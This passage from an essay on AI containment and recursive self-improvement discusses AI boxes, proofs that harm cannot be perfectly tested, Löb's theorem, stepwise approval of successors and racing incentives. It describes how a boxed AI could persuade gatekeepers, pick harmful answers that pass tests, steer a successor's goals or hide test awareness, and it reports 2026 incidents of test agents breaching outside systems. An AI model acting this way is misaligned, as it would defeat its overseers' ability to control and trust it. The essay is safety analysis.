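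The more often a gatekeeper talks to an AI, the more likely it is to persuade him to release it. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding in a single conversation. Over 200 conversations, if the chances are independent, it has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Requiring a second person's agreement lowers the risk, but by less if the same arguments convince both people. The makers could also give nobody the power to release the AI, in which case it could affect the world only through its answers.

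### Answers that people act on

Some of the boxes described earlier limit an AI to yes-or-no answers, each worth one bit. This limit may not make a box safe, because even 1,000 answers can form 2^1,000 different sequences, which is about 1 followed by 301 zeros. If people used the answers to spell out text, at five answers per character, the AI could choose any text of about 200 characters, which is long enough for a set of instructions.

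Even a strict limit on how many bits the AI can output doesn't limit harm, because bits measure only how many alternatives the AI can choose among, while the harm depends on what happens when people act on its choice. Suppose a company asks whether a new drug is safe, the AI falsely answers yes, and 10 million patients take it. If the drug kills one patient in a thousand, that one-bit answer has caused 10,000 deaths.

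A limit on bits does limit how much an AI can raise the risk of disaster. With k yes-or-no answers, the AI can make a disaster at most 2^k times as likely as it would be if the makers tossed a coin for each answer and acted on the results exactly as they would act on the AI's. Coin tosses would make all 2^k possible sequences of answers equally likely, so the chance of disaster would be the average of the chances for each sequence. A hostile AI can pick the most dangerous sequence, but the chance of disaster from that sequence can't be greater than the sum of the chances for all the sequences, which is 2^k times the average.

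If coin tosses would lead to disaster one time in a billion, the limits are as follows.

| Yes-or-no answers | Possible sequences | Highest chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 500 million |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1 in a million |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | no limit |
| 1,000 | about 10^301 | no limit |

For ten answers this is real protection, but only if the makers could safely have answered the questions by tossing a coin. The drug company can't do that, because a coin toss would release a dangerous drug half the time, even with no AI involved. People mostly want an AI's help with questions where a wrong answer would have serious consequences, and there the guarantee offers little protection. It is more useful in a field like pure mathematics, where a wrong answer may waste a few months.

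The best reply is that people can test an AI's answer before relying on it. A drug company can try a compound the AI suggests on cells, then on animals, then on a few volunteers, without having to trust the AI.

Checks that catch honest mistakes may still miss deliberate harm. Suppose there are a million plausible compounds, a thousand of them are harmful, and the company's tests catch 99 per cent of the harmful ones. Ten harmful compounds would pass. A chemist who picked at random would have one chance in 100,000 of choosing one of those ten. An AI that intended harm and could predict the tests would choose one every time. The company could improve its odds by keeping some tests secret from the AI, which is probably a better use of secrecy than hiding the AI's design. It would still have trouble detecting harm that takes ten years to appear.

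The same difficulty arises when people use a boxed AI to improve AI. The makers might train two versions of the next model and ask the AI which to keep. The answer is one bit, and it seems harmless because people trained both versions. After a thousand such choices, though, the boxed AI would have steered its successor's development without writing any code. The makers' tests would rule out obviously worse versions. But whenever two versions passed equally well, the AI would choose between them, and it might prefer the one with goals closer to its own.

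### Why no test can recognise every harmful program

The makers might try to check whether the AI's program is safe before running it, instead of judging each of its answers. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no procedure can do this for every program. Their proof depends on the mathematician Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever.

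Turing proved that no procedure can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. If a program called Halt could do this, somebody could write another program that runs Halt on its own code, then loops forever if Halt predicts that it will stop and stops if Halt predicts that it will loop. Halt's prediction about that program would be wrong in either case.

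Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a program called Harm can examine any program and its input, and always determine correctly whether running it will harm people.
2. Take any program T, with an input I, for which you want to know whether it stops.
3. Write a new program that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
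4. T can't hurt anybody while it is cut off, so the new program does harm if T stops, and does none if T runs for ever.
5. Run Harm on the new program. Its answer tells you whether T stops.
6. This would work for every T, which Turing proved impossible. So Harm can't exist.

For example, T might search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two prime numbers. Mathematicians have looked since the eighteenth century without finding one or proving that none exists. The combined program is dangerous only if such a number exists, so a perfect test for harm would have to determine whether one does.

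The argument also applies to properties other than harm. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the standard proof, which uses almost the same construction. The new program runs T first and, if T stops, behaves like some program that has the property. Alfonseca and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to intelligence and conclude that people might be unable to tell whether a machine is superintelligent.

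They call a machine containable if some method stops it from acting when doing so would harm people and lets it act otherwise. Such a method needs a perfect test for harm. They also assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They conclude that, if so, no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

The theorem is sound, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge centre for research on existential risk, points out that engineers need to judge only the program they are about to run, not every possible program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, for example, is predictable. Likewise, people proved Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers can also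 write a program so that it is easy to check, and they have proved important facts about some fairly complicated software this way.

The definition of containment is also stricter than most makers would want, since it requires a method that never blocks a harmless action. Suppose a checker approves a program only if it finds a proof of safety within a day. It will reject many harmless programs, but it will never approve a harmful one if its definition of safety is right and its proofs are valid. Alfonseca and colleagues are right that, at best, people will have to accept a small but positive rate of error in deciding whether a machine is harmful, but all of those errors could be false alarms.

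In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but argue that people could build provably aligned models from a limited set of operations already proven to be aligned. The proof would also have to cover combinations of operations. Reading a private file and sending an email may each be harmless, but doing one after the other may not be. Melo and colleagues would also require every model to stop after a finite number of steps. This helps because the argument from the halting problem needs programs that might run for ever. If a program must stop within an hour, a checker could in principle follow it to the end, but working out what its output would do to the world would still be very hard.

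Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They acknowledge that engineers verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but think that restricting a superintelligence in the same way would make it useless for problems like epidemics and poverty. CSER answers that the AI could be powerful without running arbitrary programs, just as a person with pencil and paper could do any computation but in practice does only those that serve some purpose.

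CSER is right that a useful AI needn't be able to do everything a computer can. Its advice is harder to follow with current systems, because coding agents are valuable largely for writing and running programs nobody has seen before. A box could refuse to run any program without a proof that it is safe, but that would stop most of the agents' ordinary work. Proving a particular AI safe is hard less because of Turing's undecidability result than because nobody has a formal definition of harm to put in the theorem and nobody can yet reason in detail about a network with billions of weights.

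A program can also be fairly safe without a proof that it is. *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, an earlier version by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), notes that people run billions of programs on connected machines with no guarantee that none will set off a catastrophe, and are confident for all practical purposes that none will, but that the same confidence may not be justified for a superintelligence. That seems right, since our confidence in those programs comes from long experience with similar software that isn't trying to outwit us. CSER claims only that the theorem doesn't make predicting an AI impossible, not that it would be easy.

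### A box built for an earlier system

The difficulties so far would arise even with an AI that never changed. Self-improvement adds another difficulty, because the makers choose a box after testing one system, and that system may later become a very different one.

Babcock and colleagues recommend that designers start from a threat model, an account of what the AI might want and be able to do. They call for upper and lower limits on how well AIs of different levels of intelligence could find security flaws. They also quote a rule named after the security expert Bruce Schneier, that anyone can invent a security system that "he himself cannot break". They think people can probably find and repair every flaw that is easy enough for people to find, but they see no reason to think the repaired system would hold something smarter. This makes a self-improving AI especially hard to contain, so they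 single out its ability to modify itself as something to monitor and control.

A good box could quickly become inadequate as the AI inside it improves itself. Suppose the AI's makers repair every flaw it could find in a month, but miss one that would take it ten years to find. If the AI then doubles its working speed seven times, it will be 128 times as fast and will find the flaw in less than a month, even though nobody has weakened the box or made a mistake in testing it.

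The makers could put more effort into testing the box than the AI inside will be able to put into escaping. They might run 128 copies of the tested system for a month against a replica of the box, which would give them a good chance of finding flaws that only take more effort to find before the AI does. But the test would miss a flaw that depends on an idea the tested system would never have, and a system that has become cleverer, not merely faster, may have such ideas.

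*On Controllability of AI* treats a self-improving superintelligence as the hardest case of control for this sort of reason. The easiest case is a program that plays noughts and crosses, which people can check completely because it never changes. The paper reports general agreement that restraints such as boxes are at best temporary against a superintelligence. It also argues that people may get only one attempt at the hardest case. If so, the makers can't improve the box by learning from an escape, although much of ordinary computer security improves that way.

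Developers can misjudge a container even when the AI inside it isn't changing. In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems without authorisation. AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* covered a case at OpenAI in July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* covered three cases at Anthropic, all involving misconfigured tests. The Anthropic cases are better evidence that people set up boxes badly than that an AI can escape a sound one. None of the systems at either company was improving itself, so the incidents can't show how well a box would hold a self-improving AI.

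#### Limits on computing power

The most obvious way to limit a boxed AI's growth is to fix its computing power. Having only a set number of chips in the box slows the training of any successor and caps how many copies of the AI can work at once.

But this limit, like the monthly allowance of chip-hours discussed earlier, becomes looser as the AI's methods improve. If an AI on 1,000 chips doubles the efficiency of its methods three times, it can do what would once have taken 8,000 chips. The makers could respond by reducing it to 125 chips. That would bring it back to its original speed, but perhaps not to its original abilities, since some new methods do things that the old ones couldn't do at any speed.

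Benthall's argument about fixed hardware implies that these gains must end somewhere, but nobody knows where. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single modern AI chip can use several hundred, so there may be room for much improvement even inside a small box. Brains and chips are different enough that the comparison is only suggestive.

#### Testing again after each change

To know when to reduce the limit, the makers have to keep measuring what the AI can do. They could test it again after every change and strengthen the box when necessary. Testing works better in a box than in the open because the makers control the power supply and can stop the AI. It makes no progress while it is off, however fast it improves while running, so they can test the new version for as long as they like and let it continue only when they are satisfied.

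Without such pauses, even a generous safety margin covers less and less time. Suppose the makers build a box that would hold a system eight times as capable as the one they tested, and plan to test again after three doublings. If each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last, as in the earlier example, the first three take 29 months. The tenth, eleventh and twelfth together take about four months, barely enough time to finish a three-month review.

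Pausing to test an AI after each change costs money, and its makers also have to decide what counts as a change. New weights or new code are easy to notice. But an AI can also improve by keeping better notes or writing new tools, and it may do this hundreds of times a day. It is impractical to test after every note, but if the makers test only after new training, they leave the other improvements unexamined.

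Tests also show only what an AI did, not everything it could have done. An AI may fail a task because nobody has found the right instructions, then succeed a week later when somebody does. It may also recognise the test and hold back. A reassuring result, such as a failure to break out of a replica box, is therefore weaker evidence than an alarming one. The AI's makers can partly make up for this by giving it every advantage in the test, including more time and better tools than it will have in the box.

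Lampson's rule that a confined program must keep nothing between calls would deal with growth most directly. The box would have to hold only the version the makers had tested and whatever that version could work out in one session. The makers wouldn't have to decide which notes, tools or weights counted as a change. But to keep any of the AI's improvements, they would have to copy them out of the box and judge each one themselves.

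## Forgoing self-improvement, or approving it step by step

People who have to copy each improvement out of a box and judge it might reasonably ask whether they want the AI to improve itself at all. They could build a system that stays as they made it, or let it improve in steps and approve each new version before anyone uses it. Either way, they would be running the system they had tested. Both plans are slower, so whether anyone follows them depends partly on what competitors do.

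### An AI that stays as its makers built it

Yudkowsky calls the first plan "known-algorithm non-self-improving" AI. As Arbital defines it, people build the first decisively powerful AI from algorithms they understand, and it does not extensively modify itself. It might be powerful because it runs methods similar to deep learning on a cluster the size of Google's or Amazon's. People would continuously monitor how it worked and which problems it was trying to solve. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that could solve protein folding and build nanotechnology. DeepMind's AlphaFold now predicts the shapes of most proteins without rewriting itself, but it is a specialised tool, so it is weak evidence of how much a more general system could do this way.

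An AI that doesn't improve itself would make several safety problems much simpler. Its makers wouldn't have to show that its goals and safeguards survive a rewrite. They could also more easily give it goals that refer to the right things. To make an AI protect people, for instance, they have to find whatever represents people in its internal model of the world, and an AI that rebuilt that model could break the connection between its goal and that representation. Limits on dangerous abilities would last longer too, since the AI couldn't redesign itself to regain those abilities.

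In return, the makers give up whatever self-improvement would have gained them, and nobody knows how much that is. Suppose a company has eight times a rival's computing power and leaves its AI's methods alone, while the rival's AI doubles the efficiency of its own methods every nine months. The rival catches up after three doublings, or 27 months. If each doubling takes three months, it catches up in nine months. Yudkowsky thought that, depending on such unknowns, a non-self-improving AI might not get there first even with all the effort and coordination that could reasonably be expected. This was one reason MIRI did not restrict its research to such designs.

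Leaving self-improvement out of an AI's design doesn't guarantee that the AI won't improve itself. An AI that would do better by thinking differently has a reason to build tools that think that way for it, as people did with calculators. To prevent this, its makers would have to supervise it constantly, and they might still miss some cases. Yudkowsky therefore wanted researchers to study self-modifying AI even if they meant to build an AI that doesn't modify itself, so that they could give it a way of thinking close to the one it would choose.

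Today's language models meet only part of Yudkowsky's definition. Engineers understand the training algorithm, and he did not count ordinary training as self-improvement in the relevant sense, because it never changes the algorithm into something people can't follow. But he also expected the AI's internal representations to be transparent enough for people to monitor its thoughts, and a large network's representations mostly aren't that transparent.

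### Where tool use becomes self-improvement

In a comment on the article, Christiano wrote that he saw no meaningful distinction between self-modification and AI systems doing AI research. Researchers already work with powerful computational tools, he argued, and these tools will keep getting better until human involvement no longer helps. He saw no particular point at which tool use turns into something else.

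It is hard to define what a ban on self-improvement would cover. In a small experiment described in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked a commercial AI to train the largest language model it could. It did so from a single prompt, though the resulting model was far less capable than the AI itself. When he asked for improvements, the AI tried and evaluated many of them. A ban would have to specify whether this counts as self-improvement. According to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), some companies apply the term to any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others apply it only to AI that works fully autonomously.

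Christiano also argued that if people can control one year's AI, using it to help design the next year's AI does not make control significantly harder to keep. If an AI designed a successor against its makers' wishes, he argued, they would already have lost control. He acknowledged that a very fast takeoff could make a difference, because a small failure inside a careful project might then grow into a catastrophe before anyone could respond.

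Christiano suspected Yudkowsky's real worry was that AI might become extremely good at designing capable AI while remaining much less useful for designing AI that people can control. Its makers could stick to weaker systems and slower progress, but that would require the world to coordinate well. Christiano thought this approach was "clearly doomed" unless people became convinced that the situation was dire.

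Yudkowsky agreed that this was the kind of case he feared. He thought aligning a powerful AI was harder than building one, and that AI that designs AI would help "not at all" with alignment. His example was Eurisko, a program from around 1980 that could revise its own rules of thumb. It improved itself to some extent, but its programmer, Douglas Lenat, had to handle every problem of control.

Christiano wasn't persuaded. He thought the most likely difference between improving capability and improving alignment is that researchers can check capability by measuring it, but may be able to check alignment only by asking people. That could become a serious bottleneck once AI is very fast or hard to understand. It might mean people should concentrate on control and leave more of the other work to AI, but it wouldn't mean AI couldn't help with control. He argued that if control is simply the harder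 problem, AI would speed up work on both control and capability without changing the balance between them. He conceded that keeping control through many generations of design is materially harder than achieving it once.

The experiments described earlier are evidence of the gap Christiano identified, since they improved scores a computer could check. But "not at all" already looks too strong, given the concerns Claude Mythos 5 raised about Anthropic's safeguards. Conitzer suggests a limit to such help, because if people hand alignment research over completely, their last alignment work is building the AI that takes it over, and everything afterwards depends on how well they did it.

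### Approving one version at a time

If nobody can draw a sharp line around self-improvement, the makers could permit it and control when each result comes into use. A simple procedure would be:

1. Freeze the current version, so that nothing can change its weights, code or tools.
2. Test it.
3. Let it propose a successor, in the form of a training plan and code.
4. If people approve the plan, train the successor in a box.
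5. Test the successor while the old version keeps running and watches it work.
6. If the successor passes, freeze it and start again. If it fails, go back to the old version.

In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano suggested having old versions of an AI watch new ones. He thought that people greatly overestimate how many improvements the makers would need to approve. Ten improvements of 30 per cent each make a system almost 14 times as efficient, by which time its ability to design AI has far surpassed the original work. Twenty make it 190 times as efficient. The makers should therefore expect to approve tens of changes, not billions.

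Saving up small improvements and approving them together delays an AI's progress only a little. Suppose an AI finds improvements at a rate proportional to its efficiency. If it works at its old efficiency until it has found improvements worth 30 per cent, it takes about 14 per cent longer to reach that gain than if it had used each one immediately. The reviews themselves add more delay, since ten of them at three months each take two and a half years.

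Christiano expected ordinary testing to catch most dangerous errors. The worst errors would make a new version pursue a subtly different aim while behaving almost exactly as intended, and he thought few programming mistakes would do that. This is reassuring about hand-written code, but a trained network can learn the wrong goal without any programming mistake, as the AI that collected useless keys did, and such a network may behave well in every test its makers think of.

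In *Trustworthy automated philosophy?* (2014), the MIRI researcher Benya Fallenstein replied to Christiano with a fuller version of the plan, in which the old version of the AI reads the new one's reasoning, looking for mistakes and for any thought of deceiving its predecessor. If it finds either, the makers shut the successor down and fix the fault. After ten or twenty rounds, the latest version would be much better than people at finding a reliable way to reason, and could use it to oversee the more radical changes of an intelligence explosion. Fallenstein did not trust the scheme to oversee the whole explosion by itself.

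The plan starts with an AI that has its makers' values and can reason as well as they can. Fallenstein added that it should have a clean design that both it and its makers understand, because otherwise the new version might be planning something its monitors can't see. Current models don't meet that condition. They often write out their reasoning, which a monitor can read, but Mythos 5 sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

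Fallenstein worried that even a cleanly designed AI would face situations that nobody can test. The makers can't run a hundred intelligence explosions and count how many go well. Yudkowsky at first thought it might be enough if the AI proved fifty interesting theorems and leading mathematicians found the proofs correct and insightful. Fallenstein pointed out that proving theorems doesn't test every kind of reasoning the AI would need, such as deciding what to do when it discovers that its basic picture of the world is wrong. This objection changed Yudkowsky's view considerably.

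People may also approve a version they don't understand because a persuasive AI has told them it is safe. Conitzer compares them to a judge deciding on bail after a computer has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges defer to a fairly simple program in a familiar setting, people will find it hard to overrule a superhuman AI about its even more capable successor. Reviewers could reduce this danger by deciding what counts as failure before they see the AI's case for its successor.

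But they would have to agree on the conditions first. At an October 2026 event run by the non-profit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a group that tried to list the conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. Some wanted fewer weaknesses in computer security, some a deep understanding of alignment, and some an assurance that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that the group's members were imagining different outcomes. Some pictured a stronger version of today's AI, while others expected an AI that acts in the physical world, or one whose thinking people could not follow at all.

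### Can one version trust the next?

In stepwise approval, an AI must judge a successor that may become cleverer than it is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that an AI, like a person, may not fully understand its own goals, which makes them harder to pass on. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a much simpler case, in which every AI acts only on mathematical proof, much as the Gödel machine does when changing itself. They called AIs that can approve successors like themselves "tiling agents", because the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Even in this simpler case, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 is an obstacle to such approval.

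Let T be a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let □P mean "T can prove P". By Löb's theorem, if T can prove □P → P ("if T can prove P, then P is true"), then T can prove P. So if T can't prove a statement, it also can't prove that the statement would be true if T proved it.

Suppose an AI runs a power station and takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. Let S be the statement "opening valve 7 is safe". The first AI knows that the successor will open the valve only if S is provable in T (□S). To conclude that opening it would be safe, the first AI needs to prove □S → S, but by Löb's theorem T can prove □S → S only if T can prove S. The first AI would therefore have to check every action its successor might take, which is the work it wanted to avoid by building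 a successor.

The makers can't just add □P → P to T as an axiom for every P, because T would then prove everything, including that every dangerous action is safe. The reasoning is short:

1. Write a sentence L that says "if T can prove L, then P". Arithmetic allows sentences that refer to themselves in this way.
2. If T can prove L, it can also prove that it can prove L. Combining the two gives a proof of P. T can follow this argument, so it proves □L → □P.
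3. With the new axiom □P → P, T also proves □L → P.
4. But that is exactly what L says, so T has proved L.
5. Since T has proved L, it can prove □L, and step 3 then gives it P.

The first AI could reason in a stronger system that proves T reliable. But its successor would then have to use T, the next one something weaker than T, and so on, and each generation would lose some mathematical ability. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to avoid this decline. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes them as infinite series of agents whose deductive power never falls below a fixed level. Neither would suit a real AI. One of them works only by making the first agent believe that the standard axioms of set theory contradict one another.

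Weaver's own suggestion, which is closer to boxing, is that the problem becomes manageable if the second agent is allowed to think but not act. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Fallenstein gives a working example, the theorem-proving program Milawa. It starts with a small proof checker, which users can replace with a more powerful one after proving that the new checker accepts only theorems the old one could have proved. A fixed part of the program makes the replacement, and users don't have to prove anything about that part each time. Fallenstein thought this arrangement would probably work for AI that helps programmers, but not for AI that acts in the world, because the arrangement assumes a firm boundary between the machine and its surroundings. An AI that can build a successor elsewhere doesn't need to change the fixed part.

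Modern AI doesn't decide things by proof, so the theorem may matter less than it appears. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, objected that AI's recent success came from statistical learning, and that a proof about the world still rests on assumed probabilities. Stuart Armstrong had noticed that Löb's theorem does not apply to an agent that reasons in probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, give the first basic tiling results for such agents. In the simplest one, the agent chooses a plan for every situation it might meet, and only its outward behaviour affects the outcome. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because the agent does hardly any reasoning about its later self. Like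 Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, this result also leaves out the motive to reason better.

Christiano doubted that trust between versions of an AI needed a special theory. An AI that reasons as well as people do can estimate how good a successor would be, as it estimates anything else. People trust themselves, as far as they do, because their judgement has often been right, not because they have an axiom that makes them do so, and they change their minds when new evidence shows a mistake. He expected researchers to solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, or to hand it over to that AI safely.

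His argument works well against the logical obstacle. Companies already compare models by testing them, and Löb's theorem has never prevented anyone from preferring one to another. But he assumes that the AI shares its makers' values and has well-calibrated beliefs, and the makers need to know this before they can rely on its opinion of a successor. An AI might also become good at designing successors well before it becomes good at judging them.

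### Takeoff limits

Somebody also has to decide how far the series of approved versions should go. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses the term "takeoff limits" for measures that keep a seed AI from starting recursive self-improvement, or stop the process before it produces a superintelligence. The paper treats these limits as a form of containment that comes before any box for a superintelligence.

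Barrett and Baum's model is a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use for nuclear power stations. It works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In a hard takeoff, the AI improves too fast for people to intervene, while a soft takeoff leaves them time. Either could come from more hardware, faster hardware or better software, so takeoff limits can fail in six ways. They give no probabilities for these because they consider most of the numbers too uncertain.

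Stepwise approval is meant to keep a takeoff soft by making each version wait until people approve it. It fails if the AI can make a very large improvement between two approvals, so the makers also have to limit what it can do in that time.

Barrett and Baum suggest that review boards could enforce some limits by stopping projects, redirecting money or requiring containment. They compare this to the US health department's review of risky biomedical research, which helps determine which projects the department will fund and under what safety procedures. A board might misjudge a project, have no authority in the country where it takes place, or never hear of it.

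### The incentive to go ahead

A company that waits for every approval may lose to one that doesn't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. Conitzer tests whether the situation really is a prisoner's dilemma.

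In his model, two players, which could be companies or countries, each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player that starts gains 1. Each self-improvement process causes expected damage r to both players, so if both start, each gets 1 − 2r. If only one starts, it gets 1 − r and the other gets −r. If neither starts, both get 0.

| Damage r | Both start | Only one starts | Best choice for each |
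|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 each | 3/4 for the starter, −1/4 for the other | Start, and both gain |
| 3/4 | −1/2 each | 1/4 for the starter, −3/4 for the other | Start, though both lose |
| 3/2 | −2 each | −1/2 for the starter, −3/2 for the other | Hold back |
| 3/2, counted only once | −1/2 each | −1/2 for the starter, −3/2 for the other | Whatever the other does |

In the first three rows, starting changes a player's own result by 1 − r, whatever the other player does, so a selfish player starts if r is below 1. If r is above 1/2, both players do worse when both start than when neither does. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only when r is between 1/2 and 1. Many of the people Conitzer met thought r was much higher than 1. If they are right, starting is a mistake even for a selfish player.

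The last row assumes that two processes are no more dangerous than one, for example because recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does. A player then gains by starting if the other player starts, since this adds no further damage, but loses by starting alone. It is therefore stable for both to start or for both to hold back. With damage counted this way, no value of r produces a prisoner's dilemma, because both players gain by starting when r is below 1. Conitzer expects the truth to lie between the two versions.

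Conitzer compares the last case to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Either would give up candles if he lived there alone, but if one lights them, the other gains no safety by going without. Conitzer thinks they might end up in this absurd situation out of habit, if they had always lit tiny candles and one day the shops sold only large ones. AI companies are similarly used to everyone pressing ahead.

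The two versions of the game need different remedies. In the flammable house, each neighbour needs good evidence that the other isn't lighting candles. In the prisoner's dilemma with r at 3/4, evidence isn't enough, because a player who is certain the other will hold back still gains 1/4 by starting. An agreement would also need a penalty for starting that is larger than 1/4.

Conitzer's players also agree about the risk, but real companies do not. Suppose damage counts only once, and one company puts r at 1/4 while the other puts it at 3/2. The first will start regardless. The second would have held back if it were alone, but now it does better by starting too. One optimistic company is therefore enough to bring in a cautious rival, unless somebody can restrain or persuade the optimistic one.

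### Requests and commitments

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Meta researchers Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster argue that companies have a selfish reason to keep people involved in AI research. They expect joint research to be faster as well as safer than full automation, because people and AI currently have different strengths. They want developers to build AI that is good at doing research with people, and to create tests and training data for that skill. But they offer no experiment to support their claim about joint research, and they expect AI to overtake people in more and more of the work. They also expect the result to be a superintelligence that can improve itself, so their plan would give people more chances to steer self-improvement but would not forgo it.

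*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter from frontier lab employees, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the first to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but signing it commits nobody to slow down.

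The employees had asked the government to act, but in a September letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to coordinate the pace themselves.

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026), he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, though both commitments are voluntary. The other two steps remain requests, because no company can carry them out alone.

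OpenAI's proposal that month came closest to stepwise approval. It called for safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough, before frontier training runs continue. This is also a request to the industry, not a rule. Later in September, OpenAI paused training of its own latest models. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reports that the company would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI has committed to that condition, but it decides for itself when the condition is met.

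METR's work at Anthropic suggests that evaluators inside a company can measure the pace of its research. To approve self-improvement step by step, they would also need the power to refuse the next training run.
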